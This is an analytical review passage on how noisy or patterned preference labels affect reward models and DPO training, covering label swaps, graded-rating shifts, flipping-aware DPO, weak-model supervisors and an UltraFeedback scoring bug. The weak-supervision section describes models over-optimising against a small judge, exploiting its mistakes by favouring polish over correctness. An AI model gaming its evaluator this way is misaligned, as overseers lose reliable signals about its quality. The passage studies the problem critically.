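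With enough data, errors preserve the order of two responses if the chance of a flip is below 50% and is the same whichever response won. All the noise in Gao and colleagues' experiments meets both conditions, which helps to explain why the type of noise mattered so little. The filtered harm ratings in PluriHarms, which leaned towards strictness, are closer to the length rule.

### Swapping the closest pairs

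The order can also change if errors are concentrated on certain pairs, making most of their labels wrong. Wu tested this by swapping the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the highest reward margins (the "easy" pairs) or the 30% with the lowest (the "hard" pairs). Swapping the hard pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal in both DeBERTa and Gemma, while swapping the easy pairs left it largely intact. After the hard swap, DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs in the opposite order from the version trained on the original labels. The figure was 23% after the easy swap, 20% after random swaps of 30% of labels and 44% after random swaps of half.

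This contradicts the intuition that mistakes on near-ties matter least. If two responses are almost equally good, choosing the wrong one should do little harm, and the model should learn little from it. Gao and colleagues' filter fits that intuition, since dropping close pairs improved results when most of the errors were in those pairs.

Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns. Correct labels do push the margin up harder on close pairs than on clear ones, with a strength of 0.45 at a margin of 0.2 and 0.05 at a margin of 3. But a reversed label pushes the margin down with a strength of 0.55 at a margin of 0.2 and 0.95 at a margin of 3, so reversing a label changes the push by exactly 1 in both cases. Clear pairs also tend to share features that the model can recognise, so errors on them should add up, while errors on close pairs should partly cancel.

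A rough calculation shows how surprising the result is. DeBERTa agreed with about 67% of the original test labels. Suppose its agreement was 55% on the closest 30% of pairs, 65% on the middle 40% and 85% on the clearest 30%, which averages 68%. Swapping the labels on the closest pairs would lower the average to 65%. Swapping them on the clearest pairs would lower it to 47%, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing, so there would be almost nothing left to learn from the labels.

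Knowing how Wu measured closeness might resolve the puzzle, but the paper doesn't specify which model's margins determined the groups or whether the sign of the margin counted. The calculation above ignores the sign. Elsewhere the paper defines the margin as the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. By that definition, the lowest margins would be negative and belong to pairs where the model scored the rejected response higher. Swapping those labels would make them match the model's scores, which shouldn't destroy the signal.

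On either reading, Wu reports the damage for hard pairs that one would expect from swapping easy ones. The two groups may have been reversed by accident, or the margins may have come from a model that measured something other than closeness, but readers can't check either explanation from the paper. The experiment needs repeating with a clearly defined margin before anyone relies on it to decide which labels to clean.

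### Ratings that move by one level

A label that records the strength of a preference can be wrong even if it identifies the preferred response. *Beyond Binary Preferences* tested two kinds of error in such labels using HelpSteer2, where they run from −3 to 3. "Systematic shift" noise moves each affected label one level up or down, with equal probability. Random noise replaces each affected label with one drawn uniformly from all seven levels. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B as a reward model with their own loss, which learns the thresholds between levels. With clean labels, the model scored 84.3% on RewardBench.

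| Labels affected | Score, shifted by one level | Score, random level | Winners reversed by random levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% | 11% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% | 21% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% | 32% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% | 43% |

The last column covers only pairs that originally had a winner. A random level reverses the winner three times in seven and produces a tie once in seven.

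A shift of one level can turn a slight preference (1) into a tie (0), but it never turns a preference for one response into a preference for the other. This explains how a model could score 84.6% after the researchers had shifted every label. It also means that noise rates for graded labels can be misleading, because a dataset in which nearly every label is wrong can train as good a model as a clean one.

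A coin toss determines the direction of each shift, so the errors mostly cancel out and calling them "systematic" is misleading. The experiment therefore contains hardly any of the systematic bias that the researchers say the learned thresholds absorb. A systematic shift would move every label one level towards, say, the longer response. Ties would become wins for the longer response and slight preferences for the shorter one would become ties, which would teach the model to favour length even though no winner had been reversed.

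The differences between shift levels also appear to be due to chance, since the score was lowest at 75% and highest at 100%. The researchers tested only their own loss with this noise, so the results don't show that it is more robust than an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

### A flip probability for each pair

If the chance of an error varies from pair to pair, a single correction for the whole dataset will be too strong for some pairs and too weak for others. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip probability ε for each pair. Their method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), uses the loss

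L = −log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

where p is the probability that the language model gives to the recorded winner. This is the 2017 formula that puts the flip rate inside the logarithm, except that ε now varies. A small logistic regression predicts ε from six numbers. For each of three quantities (length, log-probability under the model and DPO reward), it uses the average over the two responses and the size of the difference between them.

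Training starts with ordinary DPO, so that the language model first learns something about the preferences, and then alternates between updating the regression and the language model. The next table shows how strongly the loss pushes the margin towards the recorded winner. Negative numbers are pushes towards the loser.

| Model's probability for the recorded winner | ε = 0 (ordinary DPO) | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.8 |
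|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0 | −0.07 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0 | −0.21 |

When ε is 0.2, a label to which the model assigns low probability has much less influence than in ordinary DPO. At 0.5 the label has no influence, and above 0.5 the method treats the recorded loser as the likely winner.

To test the method, Xu and colleagues built a second logistic model on the same kinds of features and adjusted it until the desired share of pairs had flip probabilities above 0.8. They then reversed the labels of only those pairs, which made every label in that region of the data wrong. This is a harsher test than uniform flips, because the region has no correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones.

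A model that learned these labels perfectly would misrank almost every test pair in the flipped region. The first column of the table shows the accuracy that model would have if the test set had the same share of such pairs. The other columns show results for Pythia-1B on HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's data in which the chosen and rejected responses differ more clearly. The win rates are against the starting model, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

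| Labels flipped | Accuracy if the model learns the errors | DPO accuracy | FA-DPO accuracy | DPO win rate | FA-DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 98.9% | 99.6% | 87.0% | 88.7% |
| 10% | 89.1% | 93.5% | 99.2% | 34.1% | 88.9% |
| 20% | 79.3% | 83.5% | 98.1% | 30.0% | 82.9% |
| 30% | 69.6% | 73.3% | 99.0% | 21.1% | 87.7% |
| 40% | 59.8% | 58.6% | 98.8% | 26.9% | 78.6% |

DPO's accuracy stayed close to the values in the first column, so it seems to have learned most of the errors as though they were preferences. Its win rate fell much faster, from 87.0% to 34.1% with only 10% of labels flipped, while accuracy was still above 93%. The model was now worse than its starting point, which accuracy alone would again not have shown. Robust DPO did well with 10% of labels flipped, with a win rate of 82.8%, but its accuracy fell to 56.8% when 40% were flipped.

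On UltraFeedback, by contrast, flipping 40% of the labels reduced DPO's accuracy to 51.9%, but its win rate fell only from 67.0% to 64.4%. The rejected responses there may often be good enough that learning to imitate them does little harm. The damage from a pattern of errors therefore also depends on how bad the wrongly preferred responses are.

FA-DPO's results are impressive, but the test suits it because the label flips were generated with a logistic model, the same type of model FA-DPO uses to detect them. The researchers restricted FA-DPO to the length features in these tests, though, so that it wouldn't match the flipping rule exactly. On UltraFeedback's original labels, FA-DPO raised accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1%, but its win rate was no better than DPO's (66.9% against 67.0%).

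FA-DPO also cannot represent the flips in *Learning Where It Matters*. FA-DPO's features include the size of the length difference but not which response is longer, so it must assign the same flip probability whether the longer or the shorter response won. This is reasonable for modelling distraction, which can make people misjudge a long pair in either direction, but it doesn't fit a habit of choosing the shorter response.

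### Flip or minority view?

In FA-DPO, as in robust DPO, flips and sincere dissent can produce the same labels for a pair and the same loss. FA-DPO's flip probabilities can also exceed 50%, so if 60% of labels favour A, everyone might still prefer B, with 60% of the labels flipped.

FA-DPO's choice between such explanations depends on assumptions about the rest of the data. It assumes that all the labels originate from one shared set of preferences, and that outside influences such as distraction or tampering then reverse some of them. It also assumes that the six features capture where these reversals happen, and that what makes a response good elsewhere in the data also makes it good where labels are reversed. The last assumption is easy to satisfy in HH_Golden, where the better response is almost always obvious.

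The theory has the same gap, since neither of its two theorems shows that FA-DPO can learn both the right preferences and the flip probabilities when it starts with neither. The first theorem is that FA-DPO recovers the preferences that clean labels would have taught if the flip probabilities are accurate. The second is that the estimates of those probabilities converge quickly if the language model already has the right preferences, and its proof excludes pairs on which people are evenly split.

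Suppose 30% of annotators prefer short answers and vote for them whenever two responses differ greatly in length. Length difference then predicts dissent, so FA-DPO can assign these pairs a flip probability of 0.3. The corrected target becomes 100% for the longer response, and the model is trained as if every annotator preferred it. Robust DPO can make the same mistake, but FA-DPO is better at finding the pairs where a minority consistently disagrees. This risk is realistic because verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

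Knowing who gave each label would help distinguish a consistent taste from distraction, but FA-DPO does not use annotators' identities. A developer could still try to tell the two apart by showing the pairs with the highest estimated flip probabilities to the same annotators again.

### Labels from a weaker model

All the patterns so far came from rules that researchers wrote. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) instead used small language models and people working under time limits as supervisors, so that errors came from a lack of ability. They wanted to know what happens when models take on tasks that their supervisors can't judge reliably.

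They first trained a small model on correct answers and had it answer new questions, producing example responses with realistic mistakes. To make unreliable preference labels, they trained a second copy of the small model to choose between a correct answer and a worse one written by a half-trained version of the first small model. They then trained a larger model on the flawed examples and put it through several rounds of DPO. In each round, the larger model wrote two responses to every prompt, and the second small model chose between them. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely, and the models had 2 to 70 billion parameters.

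The first stage worked fairly well, since the larger models became more accurate than the small ones whose answers they had copied. DPO then improved them little or not at all, and sometimes made them worse. On the mathematics task, Ye and colleagues replaced the small judge with an oracle that compared each response with the correct answer. With the oracle's labels, DPO improved the same starting model, so the flawed examples alone had not caused the failure.

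They attribute the failure to over-optimisation. With reliable labels, DPO worked best when β was small and the model could move far from its starting point. With unreliable labels, a small β let the model exploit the judge's mistakes, while a large β stopped it from unlearning the errors it had copied in the first stage. Only a narrow range of β values brought any improvement.

The judge's errors probably followed a pattern. It had learned to tell finished answers from those of a half-trained model, but in DPO it had to compare two responses from a larger model, where both might look polished and one might contain a subtle mistake. It could easily have favoured polish over correctness. Each round of DPO would then train the model to produce more of what the judge wrongly preferred, whereas random errors would not push the model in a consistent direction.

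The comparison with the oracle doesn't prove that the pattern in the small judge's errors caused the over-optimisation, because the small judge also made more errors. AlpacaFarm showed that random label flips can cause over-optimisation too. Flipping the oracle's labels at random until they were wrong as often as the small judge's would separate the two explanations.

Ye and colleagues propose using the same unreliable comparisons to repair the example responses. Their method is called iterative label refinement. The judge compares each example with an alternative written by the larger model, and the alternative replaces the example if the judge prefers it. The researchers then train a new model on the revised set. The method outperformed DPO in all four settings with small-model supervisors, and also when people working under time limits wrote the examples and made the comparisons. A wrong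 label can damage at most one example in this method, while in DPO it changes how strongly the model favours one kind of response over another.

### A bug in UltraFeedback

Software can also introduce errors that follow a pattern. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, one of the most widely used preference datasets. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. People found the bug only months after the dataset's release, when they inspected the data by hand.

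Correcting the bug in UltraFeedback's ratings changed nearly half of the winning responses, but that doesn't imply a noise rate of nearly 50%. UltraFeedback has several responses to each prompt, so the corrected ratings may replace one good response with another that is slightly better. The harm depends on how often the bug promoted a bad response, which the number of changed winners doesn't measure.

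A bug like this is hard to catch with the usual checks. Developers normally test a reward model on pairs held back from the same dataset, and the same faulty code scored those pairs. A model that has learned the bug will match their labels and look more accurate than one that hasn't. Repeating the scoring wouldn't expose the fault either, because the code would make the same mistake each time. Reading a few hundred pairs in which the chosen response has a high score but a poor written review is a quick way to look for such faults.
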